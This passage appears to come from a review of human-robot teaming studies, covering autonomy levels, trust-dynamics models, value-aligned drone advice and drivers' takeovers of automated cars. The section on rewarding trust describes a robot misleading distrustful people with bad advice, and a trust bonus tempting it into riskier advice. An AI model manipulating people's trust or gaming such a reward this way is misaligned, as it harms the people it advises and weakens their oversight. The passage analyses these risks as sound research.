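If a designer has to choose one of these aids for everybody, the false-alarm-prone one is a reasonable choice. It raises the share of enemies found by 23 points for people with low attentional control and lowers it by 2 points for the others, or by 14 to 19 points in the comparisons that hold spatial ability constant. However, gunners with this aid found only 36% of civilians, against 49% with the miss-prone aid, and they may have had less time to look for people no alarm pointed out because they spent so much time on alarms.

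### How much should RoboLeader do?

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) varied how much of the work RoboLeader did. Thirty people from the Orlando area, averaging about 25 years old, each commanded a convoy of three vehicles: their own, a drone and a ground robot. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when they learned of a threat or an obstacle. Meanwhile, they watched camera views of the street all around their own vehicle and clicked on anyone who was armed.

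Each participant completed one mission at each of three levels of autonomy. At the manual level, they did all this themselves. At the middle level, RoboLeader kept the vehicles apart. At the highest level, it also proposed new routes, which the participant could accept, reject or modify. The researchers called this level "fully autonomous", although a person still had to approve each route change. Five times per mission, the screen went blank and the participant answered a question about the current situation.

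| Average for all 30 people | Manual | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports per mission | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Participants found more targets with RoboLeader's help than without it. The best level of autonomy differed between those who scored in the lower and upper halves on the orientation test (F(2,27) = 4.025, p = 0.030). Low scorers found more targets with each increase in autonomy. High scorers found the most at the middle level, and at the highest level their detection rate fell to about that of the low scorers.

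Each half had 15 people, so the overall detection rate is the average of the two halves' rates. Between the middle and highest levels, the overall rate fell by 1.8 points while the low scorers improved slightly, so the high scorers must have lost at least 3.6 points. If the low scorers gained 2 points, for example, the high scorers lost 5.6, or between one and two targets in 30.

On these figures, fitting the level to each person is only slightly better than choosing one good level for everyone. If everyone works at the middle level, they find 65.3% of targets on average. Moving only the low scorers to the highest level would raise that average by half their gain, or 1 point if they gain 2. Moving everyone from manual control to the middle level raises the average by nearly 11 points. People also found the highest level less tiring, with a workload score almost 8 points below the middle level's,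 which may be a stronger reason to offer it.

Awareness of the situation differed more. At the manual level, high scorers answered 84.0% of the questions correctly and low scorers 57.4%. RoboLeader brought the low scorers close to the high scorers, who didn't seem to benefit. If the high scorers never exceeded 84.0% with help, the low scorers must have reached at least 69% at the highest level, a gain of 12 points or more. The high scorers stayed ahead, so they cannot have lost more than about 7 points. A manual system for everyone would therefore disadvantage the low scorers more than the highest level would disadvantage the high scorers.

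Wright and colleagues suspect that the high scorers lost interest once RoboLeader planned the routes as well. Their eye-tracking data give this little support. Participants looked at about as many points on the screen at the highest level as at the middle one, and spatial ability had no significant effect on how often or how long they fixed their gaze. The researchers also report only the interaction, not a separate test of the high scorers' drop.

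The effect depends on which test of spatial ability the researchers use. The cube comparison test showed no sign of an interaction for either targets found (p = 0.881) or situation awareness (p = 0.672). With the orientation test, the p-values were 0.030 and 0.028, which would no longer be significant after a standard correction for trying even two tests of ability. The results may differ because the orientation test is closer to the task, since a commander has to relate several camera views to a map, but a new experiment would have to confirm that.

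The abstract also claims that people with high attentional control benefited from more autonomy and those with low attentional control did not. The evidence for this is weak, because the reduction in perceived workload did not depend on attentional control (p = 0.860) and the apparent difference in how people's pupils responded to more autonomy was not significant (p = 0.106).

### Search and rescue in Pittsburgh

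In *Effects of Spatial Ability on Multi-robot Control Tasks* (2011), Chien, Wang and Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh re-examined two earlier experiments in which operators used robots to search a simulated office building for victims. The operators watched the robots' cameras and marked each victim's position on a map. They had to work out where a robot was, which way it faced and where the victim was in relation to it. With many robots, they had to work this out again each time they switched robots.

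The researchers used a perspective-taking test, which suits this work well. People look at a drawing of seven objects, imagine standing at one and facing another, and draw the direction to a third. They have five minutes to answer twelve such questions.

In one experiment, 60 people worked in pairs, each pair with 24 robots. Those with better perspective-taking reported a lower workload (r = −0.364, p = 0.005) and deleted fewer of their own marks (r = −0.372, p = 0.047). The first correlation accounts for about 13% of the variation in workload, which makes it useful for predicting how a group will do but a weak basis for deciding what one person needs.

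In the other experiment, 30 people controlled 12 robots, once with ordinary streaming video and once with a queue of still images from the robots' cameras. The queue reduced wrong or duplicate marks from 2.3 to 1.2 per session and missed victims from 9.3 to 7.5. Participants found about as many victims either way. Many of the mistakes with streaming video, such as confusing left with right, were the kind people make when they have trouble with mental rotation.

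Chien and colleagues say in their abstract that the image queue especially helped people with low spatial ability. The correlation between test score and wrong marks was −0.408 (p = 0.031) with streaming video and −0.345 (p = 0.072) with the queue. Only the first is significant, but they are nearly the same size, and the researchers report no test of the difference. They also report that people with high spatial ability became more accurate with the queue. The safest reading is that a clearer display helped everybody without anyone having to take a test first, as the better camera did in the example at the start.

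Letting people pick their own display may not be a good alternative. In the gunnery experiment, participants with lower spatial ability tended to prefer the icons to the vibrations (r = 0.507 between spatial ability and a preference for vibrations). Chen and Terrence think this preference may have hurt these participants' performance, because looking at the icons took their eyes off the street. This is a guess, since they did not test each display on its own, but it is a reason to check whether people perform better with the display they choose.

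### High and low halves

Splitting people at the median makes results easy to present but hard to use. It puts people who score just above and just below the median in opposite groups, and treats the best and worst scorers in the upper half as the same. If the scores follow a bell curve, the split also weakens their correlation with other measures by about a fifth. The median also depends on who took part. Someone in the high half of a group of students might be in the low half of a group of pilots, so a designer cannot use the median from one experiment to assign people to settings in another. For that, researchers would have to show how the best level of autonomy changes across the range of scores.

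Another problem is that the attention questionnaire records what people think of their own attention. Its creators found that high scorers were better at resisting distraction in a laboratory task, but Chen and Terrence had found only a somewhat weak link between high scores and performance on several tasks at once. They recommended adding tests that measure attention directly. The questionnaire might partly measure confidence, and a confident person could ignore alarms without being any better at dividing attention. In that case, showing people how often the aid is right might help more than giving them a different aid.

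Several later publications repeat these findings without adding new participants. *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2009) is the journal version of the alarm experiment. *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (Chen, 2011) reviews a series of three experiments on the gunner's job, including the use of unreliable aids. *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013) is a conference paper on the autonomy experiment. It adds that people who often played action games were more aware of the situation.

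*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) comes closest to repeating the alarm experiment. This time RoboLeader itself was prone to either false alarms or misses, with a reliability of 60% or 90%, while people managed four robots. The type of error affected how well they found targets, edited routes and followed the situation. Attentional control mattered most for side tasks such as watching gauges. The abstract's main results do not include the crossover, in which each type of error hurts a different group, so building a system around that pattern would be unwise.

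Two experiments, including the autonomy experiment, support the idea that help from software narrows the gap between people with high and low spatial ability. *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports the other, in which people with lower spatial ability did the robot task as well as those with higher ability when an aid pointed out targets for the gunner. The drop among high scorers at the highest level of autonomy has less support, because only the autonomy experiment found it.

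It is uncertain how far these results apply to working operators. The gunners were students aged 18 to 34 with about two and a half hours of training, and the convoy commanders had about one hour. An army that selects its operators for spatial ability would have fewer low scorers, and months of practice with a particular robot might shrink the remaining differences or create new ones. The experiments also measured how well people found targets, kept track of events and coped with the workload, but not when they would have overruled a bad route. A person's spatial score therefore reveals little about their intervention threshold.

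## The Michigan drone experiments on how trust changes

A person's trust in a robot can change during an experiment, unlike their score on a spatial test. It may collapse after one mistake, and people differ in how far it falls and how quickly it recovers. Researchers call these changes after each success or failure trust dynamics. Jessie Yang and her colleagues at the University of Michigan have tried to measure each person's trust dynamics. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of trust to each participant, then sorted them into types.

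### A drone, a soldier and 100 houses

Participants guided a soldier through a simulated town with 100 houses, any of which might contain a threat. At each house, a drone recommended going straight in or first sending for an armoured rescue vehicle. The vehicle protected the soldier but took about 10 seconds to deploy. Without it, the soldier lost 5 points of health if there was a threat inside. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $10, depending on how long the search took and the soldier's final health. The researchers told them the drone was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

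After every house, participants rated their trust in the recommendations on a 100-point slider. The team recruited 46 adults and excluded one who failed an attention check. The remaining 45 were 23 years old on average and took about 52 minutes to finish.

The robot only advises and the person decides, so this is not quite supervision. The closest the person comes to intervening is rejecting a recommendation, which makes the experiment only indirect evidence about when somebody would stop a robot.

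To model trust, Bhat and his colleagues counted a drone's recommendation as a success if following it led to a better immediate result than doing the opposite. This judges advice in hindsight, so it can count good advice as a failure. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a threat and the drone recommends using the vehicle, which is sensible if avoiding injury matters much more than saving time. In seven out of ten such houses there is no threat, so the vehicle wastes 10 seconds and the recommendation counts as a failure.

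### Two running totals

The trust model comes from an earlier paper by Guo and Yang (2020), *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It describes trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. They work like running totals of good and bad experience. Each success adds a personal amount, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds another personal amount, wᶠ, to β. The model's prediction of the person's trust is the average of the distribution:

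trust = α / (α + β)

Four numbers therefore describe a person's trust: the two starting totals and the two weights. For most of Guo and Yang's participants, failures weighed more than successes.

Two people might both have α = 8 and β = 2, giving each a trust of 0.80. A success has a weight of 1 for both, but a failure has a weight of 4 for one and 1 for the other.

| | Failure weight 4 | Failure weight 1 |
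|---|---|---|
| Trust after one failure | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.80 | 16 | 4 |
| Long-run trust in a drone that is right 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The last row follows from a formula in Guo and Yang's paper. If the robot succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

So two people can watch the same drone for as long as they like and still end up 30 points apart.

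In the model, each new success or failure also changes trust less as experience builds up. Somebody with α = 80 and β = 20 also has a trust of 0.80, but a failure with a weight of 4 lowers it only to 0.77. A fault in the first week should therefore lower trust more than the same fault in the tenth.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each worked through 100 trials with simulated drones that detected threats correctly 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They fitted the model to each person's first ten trust ratings, then gave it one new rating every ten trials. Its root-mean-square error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point slider, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for adapted versions of two older models. Training on 40 ratings instead of 10 reduced the error only to 0.068, which suggests that designers could fit a system like this to a person with fairly few ratings. The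 error was larger, at 0.127, in the task with 100 houses.

### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

Bhat and colleagues sorted their 45 participants with k-means, an algorithm that divides people into a chosen number of clusters so that each person is as close as possible to the average of their cluster. The algorithm used two measurements of each person, the model's prediction error and the average logarithm of their reported trust. Three clusters seemed to fit best:

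- Bayesian decision makers had fairly high trust that changed in the way the model predicts. The name refers to Bayes' rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence.
- Oscillators had trust that changed rapidly and was hard to predict.
- Disbelievers had trust that was predictable but low throughout.

Guo and Yang had found the same three types among their 39 participants, using the same two measurements.

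Bhat and colleagues' participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and their attitude to automation before the experiment. Disbelievers expected less of automation than Bayesian decision makers (p = 0.005) and oscillators (p = 0.023), and were less extraverted than oscillators (p = 0.009). The paper's abstract also reports that disbelievers were less agreeable than both other groups, but neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.068 and p = 0.06). In a questionnaire after the task, oscillators reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers (p = 0.025).

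Chung and Yang ran a larger test, with 130 people and a less reliable aid, in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024). Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on the screen while a detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each set of drone photographs. They could accept the announcement or leave the joystick task to check the photographs themselves. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time. The same three types appeared, and disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. This is some of the best evidence that the types matter in practice, because Chung and Yang formed them from trust ratings alone and looked at behaviour afterwards.

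### Testing the types

The clusters differ partly because of how the researchers built them. One of the two measurements is the model's error, so an oscillator is partly someone whose ratings the model predicts badly. Their trust may really swing, or they may move the slider carelessly or judge the drone by different values. Somebody who cares mostly about time could resent waiting for the vehicle even with a threat inside, while the 2022 model would count the advice to use it as a success and predict that trust would rise.

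The other measurement is average trust, so it is unsurprising that disbelievers also reported the lowest trust in the final questionnaires. Guo and Yang chose this measurement after noticing that four participants almost always reported very low trust. Taking the logarithm of trust makes such people stand out, because the distance between 0.01 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale is more than six times that between 0.5 and 0.9. A few such participants were therefore likely to produce a cluster of disbelievers.

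The links with personality need caution because the researchers tested eight questionnaire scores in 2022. If none were related to trust dynamics and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. A standard correction for eight tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The difference in expectations (p = 0.006 across the three types) is right at that limit, while extraversion (p = 0.011) and agreeableness (p = 0.048) do not meet it.

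Chung and Yang tested 28 traits and found seven significant differences, when chance alone would produce one or two. Extraversion and high expectations of automation appeared again, which makes those findings more believable, but agreeableness did not. Neuroticism, which had shown no significant difference in 2022, was now high among disbelievers.

Chung and Yang used their seven traits to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts people into types. It classified 70% of participants correctly. How good this is depends on how common each type is. If 70% of people were Bayesian decision makers, a program that put everybody in that group would do equally well. The researchers also picked the traits using the same 130 people, which tends to make predictions look more accurate than they will be for new people.

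Low trust may also reflect a bad detector rather than a suspicious person. Chung and Yang randomly assigned participants to one of five levels of detector reliability. At 70%, the detector gave 60 "Danger" alerts in 100 trials, and 40 were correct. At 62%, it gave 44, and only 8 were correct, so distrusting its alerts was reasonable. Its "Clear" messages were right 54 times out of 56, so an attentive participant might have trusted those and checked the alerts, but the slider recorded only a single rating of the detector as a whole.

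The number of types depends on the method. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) found two types. Participants watched recordings of a simulated self-driving car going through ten intersections and played the role of its driver, who was supposed to keep watching. They pressed the space bar if they felt unsafe and wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each intersection. At some intersections, the car braked late and hard.

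Liu and colleagues clustered 138 people by 12 measurements, including initial trust, how fast it fell after bad braking and how high it was afterwards. They tried two to six clusters and chose two, which separated people most clearly. The 102 "confident" participants started with more trust than the 36 "skeptical" ones, lost it more slowly and had more left after a bad stop. Chung and Yang report that another team also found two types, "followers" and "preservers", among people who received advice from a robot.

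These results do not necessarily conflict, because clustering people by initial trust and recovery will produce different groups from clustering them by prediction error. But k-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, even when people vary smoothly from wary to trusting, and the methods for choosing the number of clusters do not exclude that possibility. The three shapes of safe set in the Berkeley study are open to the same doubt.

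A group can still be useful to a designer if it improves predictions. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their two groups and reduced the error in predicted trust by 31% compared with one model for everybody. Splitting people by age reduced it by only 5%, and splitting by gender or driving style slightly increased it. However, they sorted people using trust ratings and take-overs from the drive itself, and separating people with high and low trust is bound to make trust easier to predict within each group. A driver's age is available before the drive, but the car would have to infer whether the driver is "skeptical" from the first few intersections. Liu and colleagues propose this but did not test how often it would put someone in the wrong group.

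Their participants also saw different drives. The car braked badly at two intersections in some and at four in others, so some "skeptical" viewers may have just seen a worse drive. Like Guo and Yang's and Bhat's experiments, this one measured people in a single sitting, so we can't tell from these data whether an oscillator would still be one a few days later.

### Learning how much a person values health

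One possible explanation for an oscillator is that the person wants something different from what the robot assumes. If so, the robot could learn what each person wants. In Bhat's later experiments, the robot learns how each person weighs the soldier's health against time.

Both the robot and the person have a health weight between 0 and 1, and the rest of their concern goes to time. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a simulation in which an injury costs 10 units of health and deploying the vehicle costs 10 units of time. With these costs, sending for the vehicle is worthwhile when

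chance of a threat > (1 − health weight) / health weight

With a health weight of 0.9, the vehicle is worth the wait when the chance is above 11%. At 0.7 the threshold is 43%, and at 0.5 it is 100%, so the vehicle is never worth the wait.

The robot starts with a range of possible weights for the person and updates it after each choice. It assumes the person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, it assumes the person decides independently and usually chooses what suits their values better.

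For example, the robot may be unsure whether a participant cares more about health or time. Deciding alone, a participant who cares more about health would use the vehicle at this house with a probability of 0.9, and one who cares more about time would use it with a probability of 0.3. If trust is 0.8 and the robot recommends the vehicle, those probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.86. They are now so close that the robot learns almost nothing if the participant accepts. Refusal is seven times as likely from someone who cares more about time (0.14 against 0.02), so a single refusal would take the robot from even odds to 7 to 1 that the participant cares more about time. When trust is high, the robot therefore learns people's values mainly from their rare refusals.

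In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared three robots. One kept a fixed health weight and assumed the person shared it. Another learned the person's weight, but used it only to predict their trust and behaviour. The third, the adaptive robot, learned the person's weight and based its recommendations on it. Each participant completed a mission of 40 houses with each robot, without knowing which was which.

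The researchers ran this comparison twice, with different participants. In the first experiment, 30 people worked with robots that started from an average weight that the researchers had estimated from the 2022 participants' data. In the second, 24 people worked with robots that initially treated every weight as equally likely. In that experiment, the fixed weight was 0.5, the middle of the range.

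| | Fixed, good start | Adaptive, good start | Fixed, poor start | Adaptive, poor start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Performance score | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

With the poor start, adapting to the person increased trust (p < 0.001), agreement and the intention to rely on the robot, and lowered workload. With the good start, adapting had no measurable benefit, and people intended to rely on the adaptive robot less than on the fixed one (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suspect that small changes in the robot's behaviour made it less predictable.

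The fixed robot with a good start also had higher averages on all four measures than the adaptive robot with a poor start. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people, but it is directly relevant to whether personalisation works better than a good common setting. In this experiment, using data from 45 earlier users seems to have helped at least as much as learning about each new user from scratch.

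The starting health weight of 0.5 was a very poor choice. At that weight, the simulation's penalties give the robot no reason ever to recommend the vehicle, even though 23 of the 40 houses in the second experiment contained a threat and most people care more about health than about time. The adaptive robot therefore beat a setting that a designer would probably have rejected after asking a few users.

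Bhat and colleagues point out that their participants, all Michigan students, were a fairly uniform group, which made it easier to find a good average. Personalisation would have more scope to help in a more varied group. The first experiment had 30 participants, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from personalisation.

The performance score combined the soldier's remaining health and the time left, weighted by the preferences each participant stated before the mission. It did not differ significantly between robots in either experiment. The researchers attribute this to the screen, which showed the chance of a threat and the search times, so people could decide well without the robot and made similar choices whichever robot they had. If so, the adaptive robot gained trust by recommending what people were going to do anyway.

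Two further publications may have no new participants. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern with 12 students and a poor start, but the team was still collecting data, so these students may be among the later 24. The human experiment in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* is the same as the second experiment.

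In that paper's simulation, mismatched values damaged trust mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, the person could still trust a robot with mismatched values, because a mistaken preference seldom led to an injury. Trust was generally low even with fully matched values when the simulated person and the robot both cared almost only about health. The robot recommended the vehicle even at fairly safe houses, which was right on average, but the person judged each recommendation by what turned out to be inside. Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise between the robot's values and the person's, and add that a person's values may not be the best ones for the task.

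### Rewarding a robot for gaining trust

Besides its incentive to avoid injuries and delays, the drone in the 2022 experiment received a bonus whenever its model predicted that trust would rise. The bonus was largest for the first houses and fell to zero by the last.

The idea came from a simulation by Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, in which people who distrust a robot do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot designed only to optimize the mission can exploit this by giving such people bad advice, so that they do the right thing. The bad advice lowers their trust further, which makes the tactic more reliable. The bonus discouraged this tactic. It barely affected performance when trust started high, but when trust started at 0.33, the accurate version of the robot performed worse, with the average mission cost rising from 768 to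 833, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35.

A bonus for trust can also make the robot's advice too risky. In this model, trust rises whenever advice turns out well, so the robot is most likely to earn the bonus by giving the advice most likely to look right afterwards. Suppose a house has a 30% chance of a threat, the health weight is 0.9 and the costs are those from the 2024 simulation. If the soldier follows the advice, using the vehicle costs 1 unit (0.1 × 10), and going in without it costs 2.7 on average (0.3 × 0.9 × 10). The robot should therefore recommend the vehicle. But that advice will look right only 30% of the time, whereas advice to go straight in will look right 70% of the time. Once the bonus exceeds 4.25 units, the extra 40% chance of earning it outweighs the 1.7 units of additional expected harm, and the robot recommends going in without the vehicle. This example is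 hypothetical and the team did not observe such behaviour, but nothing in the form of the bonus prevents it.

Other researchers have also designed robots to influence people's trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Min Chen and colleagues, 2018), the robot chooses actions partly to reveal and change the person's trust so that later actions bring the team more reward. Guo and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that maximising trust alone may not improve a team's performance.

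In the second learning experiment, people trusted the adaptive robot much more and followed seven more of its recommendations per mission, but performance did not improve significantly. A supervisor who trusts a robot too much may watch it less closely or step in later, which would reduce needless interventions but increase missed failures. This would look like an improvement in an evaluation that measured only interventions and trust ratings.

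The team dropped the bonus in the later experiments. Bhat and colleagues explain that they had replaced the contrary person in the robot's model with someone who ignores distrusted advice and decides independently. The robot gains nothing by misleading such a person, as long as the two share the same values. This condition is one reason to learn a person's values even where a shared setting works well.

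A more direct safeguard would be to aim for a suitable level of trust instead of the highest possible one, and Liu and colleagues want to use their predictions for this. The Beta model shows which people would need this safeguard. Someone who gives successes twice the weight of failures will end up with a trust of 0.89 in a drone that is right 80% of the time. If trust ratings and success rates are comparable, this person trusts the drone too much, so it should remind them of its mistakes, but a bonus for gaining trust would reward it for doing the opposite.

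## Automated cars and the driving style people want

Bhat's drone had to infer each person's values from a few dozen choices in a game. A carmaker could have far more data, because most people who buy an automated car have been driving for years. The obvious plan is to record how a person drives and make the car drive the same way.

In a partly automated car, the driver supervises a robot while sitting inside it. The car controls the speed, and often the steering, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Making the car copy the driver's style will only help if people want a machine to drive the way they do.

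### Actual, believed and preferred style

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption on 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* The students first drove through a simulated town and expressway, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The 9.6-mile route had 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car.

The students later returned as passengers and rode through some of the same tasks in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell them that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own struggles with the simulator's controls.

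The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own. The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tests. Depending on the test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have. The defensiveness of the style students thought was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (r = 0.86), but much less with that of their actual style (r = 0.40).

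Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who enjoys a ride may decide that it resembles their own driving. The p-value overstates the evidence, because the analysis treats four answers from one student as if they came from four people. The difference was significant in only two of the tests. In another, several students had kept a larger distance than the defensive car, and students on average preferred more aggressive driving than their own.

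Other research is divided. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, most people preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and many misjudged which style was their own. But *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which people preferred a style close to their own, including aggressive drivers who wanted an aggressive car. These experiments used different traffic situations, and some put people in a passenger seat, so their results are hard to compare.

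### What a demonstration leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning is a common way to copy a driver. The designers list things a driver might care about, such as speed, distance and smoothness. An algorithm then searches for the weights on these that make the recorded driving look like the best choice, and the car plans its own driving with those weights. Basu's *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* points out that this assumes the demonstrations represent the best way to drive.

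Suppose two people both drive one second behind the car in front. One accepts the same gap from an automated car, while the other takes over whenever it gets closer than 1.6 seconds. Their recordings are identical, so the algorithm will give both a one-second gap, however many hours of driving it receives. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between people's actual and preferred driving styles depended on the situation, so adding a fixed amount of caution for everybody would not solve this.

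The second driver may have a good reason for wanting more room. People who brake for a queue know that they are about to brake, but a supervisor has to wait and see whether the car will. Suppose a driver normally starts braking four seconds before reaching the queue, and needs one second to notice that the car has not braked and press the pedal. If the car is set to brake at the same point but fails to, the driver starts braking with only three seconds left. To be able to start with four seconds left, the driver needs a car that brakes at five, and so wants a larger safety margin from the car without having become more timid.

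Designers therefore need data on how people respond while the car is driving. They can use interventions, as the Berkeley team did, or ask people to compare rides, as in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), which tested the idea in simulation. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) still make the older assumption that users want a car that drives much as they do, although their system also lets users set a value for the driving style.

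### Why drivers take over

In the 2024 study by Schwager and colleagues, 17 drivers recruited within Porsche commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed while they steered. The car slowed down for curves, followed the vehicle ahead and never exceeded the speed limit. The drivers covered 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. After each intervention, they recorded the reason by voice.

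| Reason for intervening | Share, giving each driver equal weight |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system was not built to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor data | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

Most interventions made out of personal preference count as needless under a safety-based definition. About four in five were attempts to go faster, speed up sooner or slow down later. On straight roads, 85% took the car above the speed limit.

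The studies differed in ways that may explain why this seems to contradict the preference for defensive driving. The students compared a defensive car with an aggressive one, while the commuters had a car that was cautious by design. The commuters also kept their hands on the wheel and knew both the system and the road. In preliminary tests, Schwager and colleagues found that people drove more cautiously when either the system or the road was unfamiliar. Some of the students' caution might have worn off with practice, but neither study followed people for long enough to find out.

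The commuters differed considerably. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and only three ever used the lever to set it below. Six drivers made over 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower limit. Part of this variation comes from the roads, since drivers could correct the car's behaviour in sharp bends only if their route had them.

Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system (Spearman's ρ = −0.60, p = 0.011). A driver who dislikes how the car behaves has reason both to intervene and to give it a low rating, so this correlation does not show that the interventions caused the dissatisfaction.

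*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined takeovers in more dangerous situations. It used 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can also record what a car's factory system does. One measurement that helps predict a takeover is looming, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. With a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 5 m per second, looming is 0.20 per second, and the car would hit the vehicle ahead in five seconds if neither changed speed.

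Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to the way people drove in 822 cases after taking over. Leaving out a short delay, it is

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^(−0.22) × looming

In the example, a driver travelling at 20 m/s would brake at about 2.9 m/s². The researchers then used the formula to simulate what a person would have done in the second before each moment of assisted driving. If looming was higher in the real drive than in the simulation, the car had braked less than a typical person would have.

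Each extra 0.01 of looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. If a person would have brought looming down to 0.18 in the example, the car's 0.20 raises the odds of a takeover by about 44%. However, adding this excess to a model that already included closing speed and looming only raised its accuracy from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The formula is also the same for everybody, so it helps to predict when drivers take over, but not which drivers do so early.

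Other predictors come mostly from studies in which the car asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found average response times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. Urgency generally shortened them, and tasks that took the driver's mind off the road lengthened them. *When Context Dominates* (2026) lists age, driving experience, familiarity with automation and perception of risk among the factors that affect takeovers. Response time to a request doesn't measure how much danger a driver tolerates before stepping in unasked.

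Wang and Zhou's data also show why a late takeover is risky. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. The gap keeps shrinking while the driver's braking takes effect. Some of these drivers were probably correcting real failures. In about 30% of 323 reviewed cases of rapid closing, the recorded data missed the vehicle ahead, picked it up late or misrepresented it.

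### Fewer takeovers in a simulator and on a test track

A later analysis of the Porsche commuters found that drivers consistently intervened at particular places, such as a few curves on the way to work, but not at every similar place. This is some evidence that their preferences were stable over a week, although a single score from timid to bold would describe those preferences badly. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, therefore built a system that learns a separate speed for each stretch of road.

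The system assumes that drivers react late and then overcorrect. If the driver presses the accelerator for 100 m, the system extends the change 50 m backwards, to where the driver probably first wanted it. It then averages the driver's speed and its own. If the car would have driven at 60 km/h and the driver went at 80, the car tries 70 next time. If the driver goes up to 80 again, it next tries 75. The system directly copies changes the driver makes with the speed lever.

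In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove the same 4.5 km route several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one. Interventions were in effect for 54.7% of driving time with the ordinary system and 23.0% with the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 preferred the adaptive system's speeds.

The first of these figures exaggerates the reduction in effort. A driver who pulls the lever once and drives 5 km/h faster for a minute counts as intervening for the whole minute. Once the adaptive system has learned that speed, the same minute counts as having no interventions. The share of time spent on the pedals is a better measure, and it fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. Everybody used the adaptive system last, so practice may have contributed to the reduction.

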